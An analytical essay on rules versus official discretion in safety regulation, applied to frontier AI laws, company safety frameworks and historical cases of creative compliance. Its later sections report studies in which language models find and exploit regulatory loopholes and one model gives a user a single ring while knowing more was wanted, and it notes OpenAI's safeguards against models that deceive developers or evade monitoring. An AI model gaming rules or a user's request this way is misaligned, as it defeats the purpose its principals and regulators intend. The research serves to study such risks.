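# Rules and Human Discretion in Safety Regulation

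## The argument that safety rules need human judgment

Safety regulation limits the harm that dangerous products and activities can do. It covers cars, medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and governments have recently begun to extend it to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whoever drafts a safety law has to decide how much to fix in writing beforehand and how much to leave to the officials who will apply it. Suppose a company applies for a permit to train a new AI system and meets every written requirement, including the tests and the security plan. The official reviewing the application has watched the company for years, however, and believes it will drop its precautions as soon as they become expensive. If the law entitles every qualifying applicant to a permit, she has to grant it. If the law lets her weigh the company's character, she can refuse, but a successor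 who dislikes the company for a worse reason could refuse too.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Legal scholars usually discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished them by when a law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, so applying it means only checking the facts. With a standard, they state an aim, and a court or agency works out what it required after somebody has acted. Under a rule such as the American speed limit of 65 miles per hour, only the driver's speed affects the legal result, as Korobkin (2000) noted in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*. Under a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a judge also has to consider the fog, the traffic and the state of the tyres, and the driver has to guess beforehand what the judge will think.

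*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats when a law's content is decided and how detailed it is as separate properties. A table of speed limits for every combination of road, vehicle and weather would be very complicated, but it would still be a rule because it would be complete before the driver set out. Permits fit this scheme with one adjustment, which is that the official decides before the company trains or releases anything but after it has bought hardware, hired staff and written its plans. Under a standard, the company makes those expensive decisions without knowing what will satisfy the official, and it may spend too much or too little on precautions.

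Discretion is an official's power to decide by judgment when no rule dictates the outcome. A standard nearly always gives some discretion to whoever applies it. Officials can also have discretion in enforcing a rule, as when a police officer lets a driver who was doing 95 go with a warning.

A safety rule can forbid harmless conduct or permit dangerous conduct, because it regulates a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm. A speed limit, for example, restricts speed in order to prevent crashes. A driver doing 100 km/h on a straight, dry, empty road at noon endangers almost nobody but still breaks the law, so the limit is over-inclusive. A driver doing 85 in freezing fog may kill someone while obeying the limit, so it is also under-inclusive. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing a book on rules by the philosopher Frederick Schauer, reports his view that over- and under-inclusive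 rules are not defective. A rule is a generalisation that people have agreed to follow even in cases it does not suit, and if they set it aside whenever it misfired, they would be back to deciding each case on its merits.

AI laws have the same problem, with a second proxy added. Most of them start from the amount of computation used to train a model, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn only a proxy for risk. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold, the value at which obligations begin, at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), and California's 2025 law sets its own at 10^26, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*.

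Unlike the driver in the fog, companies sometimes look for gaps in the rules. Creative compliance means meeting a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, and someone who does it is colloquially called a rules lawyer. A regulator can respond by tightening the rule, but this increases its restrictiveness, the amount of safe and useful activity that the rule prevents or delays.

Rules still have the large advantage that people can easily find out what they require. For that reason, Kaplow expected people to follow rules announced in advance more closely than standards whose content is settled later. This advantage is worth more when the law governs more people, because a detailed rule takes about as much work to write for five companies as for five million drivers. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models.

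### The model bill of April 2024

On 9 April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research and advocacy group in Washington, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete model bill for members of Congress to take up or adapt. The bill would have put the official's dilemma at the centre of AI regulation. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) justified it by arguing that private AI companies "lack the right incentives" to deal fully with the risks of their own products. The most detailed public reading is Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), an essay in his AI newsletter that goes through the bill section by section.

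The bill would have created a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems by how much concern they raise. Developers of small systems, at first those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, would owe nothing. Developers of medium-concern systems would register their training plans and test every month, and would have to stop training and report if a system scored 80% on any of a set of listed benchmarks. High-concern systems would need permits, of four kinds:

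- A hardware permit would cover one particular collection of computing equipment.
- A training permit would cover one system, with the features that the developer had declared in advance.
- A permit for model weights would cover possession of one set of weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and lets anyone who holds a copy run it.
- A deployment permit would cover the release of one final version to a specified set of users.

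A substantial change would mean a fresh application, with a form of under two pages for uses such as fraud detection.

Officials would score each application against rubrics that the agency revised at least once a year. Many of the rubrics concern the project, including protection against theft, a maximum budget for computation, and evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. Others concern the applicant, including its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out the plans it had filed, and how well it had shown that it could forecast its systems' capabilities. That wording would let the official in the permit office act on her distrust. Mowshowitz concluded that a company would not be entitled to a permit merely for following the rules.

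The bill was aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of these companies have also published their own rules, called safety frameworks, which say which capabilities trigger which safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone to make a biological weapon, the framework may commit the company to guard the model's weights more closely and to block such requests before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with frameworks and analyses their common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but by November 2025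 some of their contents derived from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or from California's law, and METR (2025) marks which parts derive from each. Outsiders now grade the frameworks too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, contains 780 scores, each rating one company on one criterion, with reasons.

A framework gives a regulator something to check, but it can't show whether the company will follow it under pressure. In some industries, operators instead give the regulator a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone then has to judge whether the argument is sound.

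### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz argued for human judgment in a few dense paragraphs about the permit scheme and returned to the point throughout the essay. His argument has five steps.

1. Technical rules work, at best, if companies respect their spirit. He reports reaching this verdict every time he looks at a set of technical proposals, because a company willing to use lawyers against the wording would find gaming it too easy.
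2. If regulators may not ask whether a company is acting in bad faith, or is simply unwise, the rules must be more restrictive to achieve the same safety. They have to hold against the worst applicant, and every other applicant has to live under them.
3. Some gaps cannot be covered at all, at least in any reasonable way.
4. Fixed requirements are hard to correct. Nobody yet knows what the proper requirements for advanced AI will be, and he has little hope that Congress could keep rewriting them as the technology moves.
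5. Officials who enforce the spirit of the rules can do better on all these counts, but their power opens the way to favouritism and capture. Capture is a regulator's coming to serve the firms it regulates, or another private interest, instead of the public.

He did not think the bill had struck the right balance. He was uncomfortable with its reliance on reputation, which he could imagine an administration using to refuse Elon Musk a permit or to lock out newcomers. He also distrusted the scoring, because a company might gather enormous resources, collect as many points as it could on every rubric, and then wait for an answer without knowing what would decide the outcome. He wanted more of the training rubrics turned into "clear rules and hard requirements", with more of them specified in the bill. In his conclusion, he strongly agreed that requirements should be flexible, holistic and open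 to periodic adjustment. He was less confident about giving an agency broad discretion over the decisions, but admitted that he knew of no better arrangement.

Opponents of the bill objected to the same power. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that companies would need permits which the agency "can arbitrarily condition". He extended the charge to SB 1047, a Californian bill of the same year, in which he counted more than 30 uses of "reasonable" and its variations. Since an agency would decide what counted as reasonable, he thought the word concealed the agency's power. In Kaplow's terms, he was objecting to standards in general.

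Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's director, answered him in a *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, mostly on other points. He wrote that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models, though Mowshowitz read it as putting weather forecasting on the list for the short form. He also wrote that it required regulators to apply the safety rules fairly to open-source projects. "Fairly" is itself a standard, so this would have done little to reassure a reader who shared Chilson's worry. The Center for AI Policy (2025) changed more in the version it released a year later, which required independent auditors to certify a system's safeguards before the agency issued a deployment permit and exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. The spending threshold is a rule in the strict sense, but the agency could still have demanded further safeguards after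 a successful audit. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) again invited Congress to use all or part of the text.

Congress has not enacted either version, though according to the Center for American Progress, the US government's 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models have introduced licensing by other means. Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants this kind of discretion tied to a procedure. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, its proposal, calls for a "rules-based approach" to stopping a deployment, with a fair and clearly defined process. One of the two triggers is that a model poses "substantial risks to public safety", so an official following that process would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

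### Which steps are empirical and which are logical

The claim that rules must be stricter if they ignore bad faith is a logical one. If two companies file identical plans but only one will carry its plan out, a rule that looks only at plans has to treat them alike. If a regulator with discretion would have turned the other company away, a rule can be as safe only by requiring more of both. No survey of regulators could refute that reasoning, but evidence can undermine its assumptions. If companies hardly differ in good faith, or if officials can identify the dishonest ones no better than chance, letting officials consider bad faith gains nothing. The extra burden on the careful company also depends on how many bad actors there are and how much harm they would do.

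A further assumption is that stricter requirements bind the unfaithful company at all. If it would ignore a demanding plan as readily as an easy one, tightening the rule burdens the honest company without making anyone safer. Such disregard is one source of the gaps that Mowshowitz believes no reasonable rule can cover. Another is ignorance, since nobody can write a specific rule against a danger that nobody has thought of. So it is close to a logical truth that some gaps will remain, but whether the remaining gaps in AI are serious is an empirical question.

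His opening claim, that technical rules fail unless companies respect their spirit, is entirely empirical. He supports it with his own reading of draft proposals, which is informed opinion and can't replace a record of what regulated companies have done.

The claim that fixed requirements are hard to correct is empirical too, and it supports only part of the case for flexibility. The term often covers both the power to change the rules for everybody and the power to decide differently about one applicant. The model bill contained both. It required the agency to review its thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year, which the agency could do without considering whether it trusted a particular company. Slow legislatures are therefore a reason to let an agency amend its rules, but not to let it weigh companies' reputations. The argument for that second power has to rely on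 bad faith and on gaps that rules cannot cover.

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar recommendation for different reasons. They propose that governments begin with high-level principles (their word for what Kaplow calls standards), have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up regulators' expertise, and move towards specific rules over time. Their main reasons are that the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are still new, and regulators are better placed to assess what a company has done than to prescribe it in detail. Their conclusion would change if those conditions did, and they say that anyone who rejects their assumptions may prefer more rules. Mowshowitz's reasoning doesn't depend on those conditions, since a company can game the rules of a mature technology as well as those of a new one.

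Bad faith matters at one point in Schuett and colleagues' scheme, where it counts against standards. Under a principle, the regulated company is the first to interpret the law. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives are out of line with the public interest, so they insist on close oversight. Unless an official can reject the company's reading, a standard is easier to exploit than a rule because there is less wording to get around.

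Whether judgment works better than rules is an empirical question about real officials. The danger of favouritism is partly built in, because a regulator who may distinguish trustworthy companies from untrustworthy ones can use that power to pick winners. How often regulators abuse that power also has to be checked against the record. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz printed in the essay, thought one of the bill's biggest failings was that it relied so heavily on top officials embracing the spirit of the assignment. The bill needed good faith from the agency instead of from the companies, and the President would appoint the agency's head with the Senate's consent.

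## How companies obey a rule's wording and defeat its purpose

Tax law and company accounting provide a long record against which to check Mowshowitz's first claim, that technical rules fail unless companies respect their spirit. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan used that record in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), an article on companies that use the letter of the law to escape its effect. They also doubted that detailed rules are as predictable as their defenders believe. If a company's lawyers can argue that a new kind of transaction falls outside a rule's wording, nobody knows whether the rule covers it until a regulator or court decides. A rule challenged in this way loses part of the advantage that Kaplow saw in rules, because courts settle some of its content after companies have acted.

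### From proxy to patch

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's armoured ships to 10,000 tons each, using tonnage as a proxy for fighting power. German designers saved weight with welded hulls and diesel engines, which let them fit much heavier guns than other navies' cruisers of that size carried. The ships became more dangerous while their tonnage stayed close to the limit. The finished ships were over the limit and Germany understated their weight, so the case also involved cheating, which often accompanies gaming.

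Whether a workaround is worth the trouble depends on a simple sum. Suppose a rule costs a company *g* dollars a month, and the workaround would cost *r* dollars a month to run. Finding it costs *S*. Defending it costs *D*, which covers legal opinions, arguments with auditors and the risk of a scandal. If the regulator takes *T* months to close the gap, the company comes out ahead when

*T* × (*g* − *r*) > *S* + *D*.

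In an invented example, complying with a rule costs a company $2 million a month, while a workaround costs $0.5 million a month, plus $3 million to find and $6 million to defend. The workaround saves $1.5 million a month, so the company breaks even after six months. If the regulator reliably closed gaps within five months, it would deter the company without punishing anyone. If it took a year, the company would end up $9 million better off.

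After the regulator patches the rule, the company can look for another workaround, now in a longer text. This cycle may not continue forever. If each patch leaves smaller gains or more expensive workarounds, complying eventually becomes more worthwhile than avoiding the rule, and the company complies. Regulators can also raise *D*. For instance, many countries' tax laws let a court disregard an arrangement whose only purpose was to avoid tax.

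Most workarounds use one or more of four moves:

- A company can stay just under a threshold. An AI developer facing the European line of 10^25 operations could stop training slightly short of it and look for other ways to improve the model.
- It can change category. Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser, a small family car, so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, and its fuel economy then improved the average for Chrysler's trucks.
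- It can manipulate the measurement. A school that receives money according to its graduation rate can push out weak pupils before their final year.
- It can move elsewhere, for example by booking a transaction through a subsidiary in a country whose law is more convenient.

Staying under a threshold is often what the regulator wanted. A driver who slows from 95 km/h to 89 obeys both the wording and the purpose of a 90 km/h limit. Staying under a threshold is creative compliance only if the harm remains, and people can disagree about how much of the harm remains.

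### Lehman's quarter-end loans

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, used several of these moves at once. From the middle of 2007, investors and rating agencies wanted investment banks to reduce their leverage, which is roughly the ratio of a bank's assets to the shareholders' money behind them. Lehman could have sold assets, but by then many would have sold only at a heavy loss. Instead, it relied on Repo 105, a device it had developed in 2001.

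In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities such as bonds in return for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is a loan with the bonds as collateral, and banks record it as one. But the American accounting standard of the time treated the deal as a sale if the bank had given up control of the bonds. One test of control was whether the bank could pay substantially all of the cost of replacing them.

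Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, described how the company used the accounting test for a sale in *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas* (2010). Lehman reasoned that if it handed over bonds worth $105 for $100 in cash, the cash would not cover the cost of replacements, so it had given up control and could record a sale. Its internal accounting policy therefore treated bonds worth at least 105% of the cash as sold, and bonds worth less as security for a loan. Lehman usually offered the extra bonds without being asked, because it wanted to record a sale. It was arranging transactions to pass a test that accountants were supposed to use to recognise sales.

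The standard also required a true sale in law, and auditors normally wanted a lawyer's opinion confirming it. Lehman could not get one under American law. The London law firm Linklaters gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's London subsidiary, so Lehman ran the deals through London, even though many of them used securities that belonged to its American companies.

A bank with $350 billion of assets and $25 billion of shareholders' money has a leverage of 14. If it "sells" $50 billion of bonds for a week and uses the cash to pay off other debts, its leverage is 12 on the day it reports. Lehman's deals typically lasted seven to ten days and peaked at the end of each quarter. Valukas (2011) put them at $38.6 billion, $49.1 billion and $50.38 billion at three successive quarter-ends in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Role of the Accounting Profession in Preventing Another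 Financial Crisis*. Lehman's former financial controller told him that there was "no substance to the transactions". The deals also cost Lehman more than ordinary repos, but the extra expense was worthwhile if they held off a downgrade by the rating agencies.

Lehman's auditor maintained that it only had to make sure the accounting was correct, and that Lehman's motive did not matter. When Valukas asked whether a company could follow an accounting rule exactly and still mislead its investors, the lead auditor replied, "You've got to ask an attorney."

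Lehman's repo deals are a less pure example of creative compliance than people sometimes suggest. Valukas left open whether they met the accounting standard at all. He did not need to decide, because other requirements obliged Lehman to give investors a fair picture of its finances, and he found enough evidence for claims against senior executives and the auditor on that ground. Lehman had also falsely told investors that it treated all its repos as loans. Valukas attributed the bank's collapse to its buying too many assets it could not sell and then losing its lenders' confidence, not to the repo deals.

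In 2008 Lehman exploited a vague idea of liquidity as well as a precise rule about repos. Banks keep a liquidity pool, a reserve of cash and easily sold assets for emergencies, but nobody had defined what could count towards it. Lehman's treasurer included assets that could be turned into cash within five days, the Securities and Exchange Commission used a limit of one day, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York judged assets case by case. Lehman counted assets that it had already pledged to other banks. On 10 September 2008 it announced a pool of about $41 billion, but two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash. Officials at both agencies knew that Lehman counted deposits it had posted with other banks, and disagreed with this, but did not make it change the published figure, although they could have. Valukas asked Congress for a common, concrete definition.

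### German banks' estimates of their own risk

One bank's collapse can't show how common gaming is, because investigators write long reports about failures but not about rules that companies follow. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) provides better evidence because it covers every German bank that used a particular set of rules.

The rules concerned capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must have to absorb losses. Under the first international agreement, Basel I, nearly all loans to companies required the same capital, regardless of the borrower's risk. Critics objected that this encouraged banks to choose the riskier loans within each category, since those paid more interest and required no more capital. Basel II, which came into force in 2007, was meant to fix this. It let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate the probability that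 each borrower would default within a year, and set the capital for the loan accordingly. A supervisor had to approve each model first. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 chose to use their own models. These were large banks that made about half of the loans.

The change gave Behn and colleagues a natural experiment, because banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks, and both estimate its chance of defaulting in the coming year. Only the first bank's estimate determines a capital requirement, because the second bank is still waiting for approval. The two estimates should be about equal, since they describe the same firm in the same year, but the study found that estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. Correcting the median estimate for a bias of that size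 would have raised the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The averages for 2008 to 2012, from the central bank's register of large loans, show the same thing more crudely:

| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate does not yet set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
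| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Loss rates, like default rates, ended up higher on the portfolios under the new system. The first write-offs were about equal in the two groups, but after banks made later corrections, the gap was 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points. The banks also charged higher interest on loans that they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk and left it out of their estimates. Behn and colleagues calculated that, if the banks had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

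The banks shaded their default estimates downward most where they had the most to gain. Honest error could explain a gap between forecasts and outcomes, particularly around a financial crisis, but it less easily explains this pattern. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital on loans that already look very safe. For those loans, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06% when the actual rate was 0.53%. For the riskiest quarter of loans, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than well-capitalised banks did for the same borrower. Among loans from the best-capitalised banks, the underestimate disappeared and even reversed.

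How they did it is less clear. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, so the banks probably didn't rewrite old figures. The bias was larger in loans they made after the reform. A model can use softer information, such as the quality of a firm's managers, and one plausible explanation is that bank staff recorded less unfavourable information of this kind once it became expensive. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and they allow for other interpretations. The order in which portfolios moved is unlikely to explain the bias, because banks had to start with their better models, which should have made the estimates more accurate.

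The researchers conclude that simpler rules, with less discretion for banks, might work better. Here the companies had the discretion, whereas Mowshowitz wants to give it to officials. AI companies that interpret their own safety frameworks are in a position like the banks'. But officials had discretion here too, since supervisors examined every model and could delay approval until they were satisfied. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors did not catch a bias that researchers later found by comparing banks.

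Here too, regulators patched the rules and banks searched for new gaps. Banks exploited Basel I's broad categories, so regulators let them estimate risk more finely. Banks then exploited those estimates, so the next agreement, Basel III, restricted their modelling choices. Behn and colleagues quote the economist Edward Kane, who wrote in 1977 that controls and markets "chase each other round and round".

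### American limits on chip exports

The United States has repeated the same cycle with AI chips since 2022. In October of that year, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The purpose was to slow China's development of advanced AI, particularly for military use. As a proxy, the rule used two measurements together: how fast a chip calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The limit for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second.

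In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both calculating power and the speed of data exchange. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but stayed under the data limit by exchanging only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. The Bureau revised the rule that October, dropping the test of data exchange and relying on calculating power, so the A800 and H800 also needed licences.

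Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368 on the new scale, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of control began. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters greatly for running a model, as opposed to training one. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still enabled AI, she would control it the very next day. The government did not control the H20 until April 2025, about sixteen months later and under a new president. Officials then told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or its speed of data exchange. Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion.

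The Bureau used its discretion in sending the letter. It can tell a single company that it needs a licence without first rewriting the published rule, so a letter is its quickest way to act on the purpose of the controls. Officials could reverse the decision just as quickly, and within a few months they had begun to grant licences for the H20.

Nvidia did all this openly, and it is debatable whether it was gaming the rules, since the government had published its limits and the company built chips that respected them. Each redesign also reduced some of the harm that worried the government. Slower data exchange hampers training that uses thousands of chips together, and the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. A rule can therefore achieve part of its purpose even when a company designs around it. But each correction to the rules took at least a year, and in the meantime Nvidia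 sold large numbers of chips that the government later decided to restrict.

Chinese companies could also use the fourth move, because an export rule applies when a chip crosses a border. A company in China can rent computing power from chips that stay in a data centre in another country. In January 2025 the government tried to narrow this gap with the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide licensing rules, but the next administration dropped it within months. Members of Congress also proposed a Remote Access Security Act. A federal rule on remote access took effect only in November 2026, four years after the first controls.

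### AI models that search for loopholes

Lehman, the German banks and Nvidia could all afford experts to read the rules for them. Smaller companies usually can't. Much of the law works tolerably well because looking for gaps in it costs more than most people would gain. AI could change this by reducing *S*, the cost of the search.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model finds loopholes without being asked to. The researchers built 72 simulated regulations and based 32 of them on real ones with a known history of loopholes, including American rules on insider trading, drug patents, bankruptcy and airline tickets. They removed the amendments that lawmakers, courts or companies had later made to close the gaps, and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 regulations contained loopholes that the researchers had planted, and the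 last 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds of magical academies and interstellar alliances.

The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave it the regulation, a role such as air traveller, and a list of outcomes that gained or lost points. They told it to score well and did not mention loopholes. In each of ten rounds it wrote six plans. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into actions from a list that the first model couldn't see, worked out the consequences and calculated the points. A plan that broke the current rules received no points. The researchers used the scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules for the next round.

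To decide whether the model had rediscovered a historical loophole, the researchers used Gemini-3-flash to compare each plan with each real amendment and judge whether the plan exploited the weakness that the amendment had closed. They checked a sample of 100 of these judgments against human labels. Two people labelled each pair, agreeing on 83%, and a third settled the disagreements. Gemini-3-flash's judgment matched the final human label in 93 cases.

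On this measure, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes closed by the historical amendments. About 91% of the strategies it produced matched a real amendment. A single plan for the air traveller matched nine of the ten changes that airlines made to their terms. In the drug-patent simulation, the patches against the model's plans followed the same order as the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, then continued with measures that Congress has debated but not passed. Four other small models trained the same way rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the loopholes.

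When the researchers asked the original model, without their training, for all 60 plans at once, it rediscovered 53.75% of the loopholes. Training improved the model and made its plans more specific and feasible, but most of the ability was already there, so a company would not need a research team to get most of the benefit.

Some of that ability may be memory, since people have written about all the historical loopholes and the models' training data may have included those accounts. The invented worlds were a check on this. In them, the trained model still found 52% of the planted loopholes, and the untrained model found 61% with the same number of attempts. Recall alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the researchers had chosen loopholes that a model could discover.

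Patches slowed the model but did not stop it. Liu and colleagues continued five of the historical simulations for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding new loopholes throughout, including 64 in the drug-patent case and 65 in the airline case. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans satisfied the new wording and worked in much the same way. Still, most of the best scores came early, and by the last round the share of plans that passed had fallen to zero in four of the five simulations. By then the drug-patent rules had acquired 58 extra constraints, which an honest company would also have had to follow. In a separate test, making the penalties for bad outcomes up to twenty times larger delayed the first successful exploit but made little difference to how many loopholes the model found.

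The models' own safeguards did not help much either. The model often refused when the researchers bluntly asked for a way to hack the system, but it almost never refused when they asked it to score as many points as possible. When asked to review the strategies it had found, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative.

Liu and colleagues present these simulation results as evidence for a mechanism and don't estimate the damage in the real world. The simulator allowed only a fixed list of actions, AI models did the scoring and most of the judging, and the experiment did not include the strongest commercial models. It also left out institutional safeguards such as human review and monitoring after a rule takes effect. The experiment therefore covered the search for a workaround but not its defence, since no simulated company had to find a law firm willing to sign an opinion, as Lehman did,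 or explain itself to a judge. In the invented example, if AI eliminated the $3 million cost of the search, the company would still have to spend $6 million defending the workaround, and would break even after four months instead of six.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested, on a much smaller scale, whether a model that can find a gap in an instruction will also use it against someone whose wishes are clear. The researchers told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it correctly answered every time that the user wanted more than one. Handing over one object was therefore a form of creative compliance, because it satisfied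 the wording of the request but not the purpose the model had identified.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one object, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more. In a second experiment, the models had to apply a rule of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on which two conditions are grouped together. Larger models tended to choose the reading that benefited them more, but none did so consistently. When the rule concerned tax, many models' answers also indicated that the government would prefer them to pay less, so choosing the reading with the lower tax was not clearly an exploit. Choi and colleagues wrote the conflict of goals into the instructions, each test was a single exchange with no consequences, and the models were already old by late 2026. Still, people are less inclined to use a loophole against their boss than against an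 equal, and it is worrying that the models' behaviour did not vary consistently with whom they were dealing with, or with whether the object was a paper clip or a sports car.

### The same tools in a regulator's hands

Regulators can run these searches too, even before a rule takes effect. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) built a prototype for this in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* They translated a selection of company and tax laws into formal logic and had a program generate many ways for a multinational to organise the same business across several countries. A language model let users describe companies and new tax rules in ordinary English. Since the business was the same in each case, after-tax profits should have been about the same. In the simulation they clustered at distinct levels, a sign that some structures were benefiting from gaps in the law. The most profitable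 group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law, which pointed to part of a well-known scheme that multinationals had used for about twenty years. Fratrič and colleagues knew what they were looking for and had chosen the laws to match, so the prototype has not yet found an unknown loophole, but it does show how a legislature could look for one in a draft.

Lawmakers have other advantages. They decide when to publish a rule, so they can spend months testing drafts in private. They can amend it afterwards, and they decide who hears disputes about it. They can also leave fewer loopholes, for example by forbidding an activity unless a company has a licence, or by requiring it to take place where inspectors can watch. A government could reserve the strongest AI models for its own use while it drafts. A small company with an ordinary model would then be looking for loopholes in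 a text that a stronger model had already checked for them.

Companies can move faster than regulators, and frontier developers can move faster than most companies. Frontier developers can use a new model on the day they finish training it, while government agencies tend to adopt new technology slowly. Companies can also study a published rule for as long as they like, whereas the regulator sees little of what they do in private. The regulator has to find every gap in the rule, because a company needs only one that works. Vague standards offer some protection, but they depend on officials or judges examining each case. If AI lets thousands of companies produce plausible arguments for their workarounds, each case could take weeks to examine, and the companies would carry on in the meantime.

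Better drafting tools shorten only part of the delay *T*. An agency might find a gap and draft a good fix in an afternoon, but in most legal systems it would then have to consult the public, answer objections and perhaps defend the change in court before anyone had to obey it.

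## Disputes over the wording of AI companies' safety frameworks

Between August 2025 and July 2026, critics accused four leading AI developers of evading commitments in their own safety frameworks. Most of the accusations came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. If technical rules for AI can work on their wording alone, these frameworks should be an easy case, because each company chose the wording of its own framework, knows what it meant, and can amend it quickly without consulting the public or satisfying a court.

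### OpenAI's safeguards against its own models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model could create unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

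A table in the framework lists each capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI should then apply. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI must have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" in place for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model itself, in case it deceives its developers or pursues aims they did not intend. The risk column includes a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". According to this passage, models that can get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The safeguards column does not include the condition about long-range autonomy.

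On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), states that this was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule this out, so it chose the cautious rating. OpenAI did not apply the misalignment safeguards because it considered them necessary only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

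The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said the safety report had clarified what it meant, and maintained that it was complying with the law. OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that experts inside the company agreed the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing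 the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several of these disputes.

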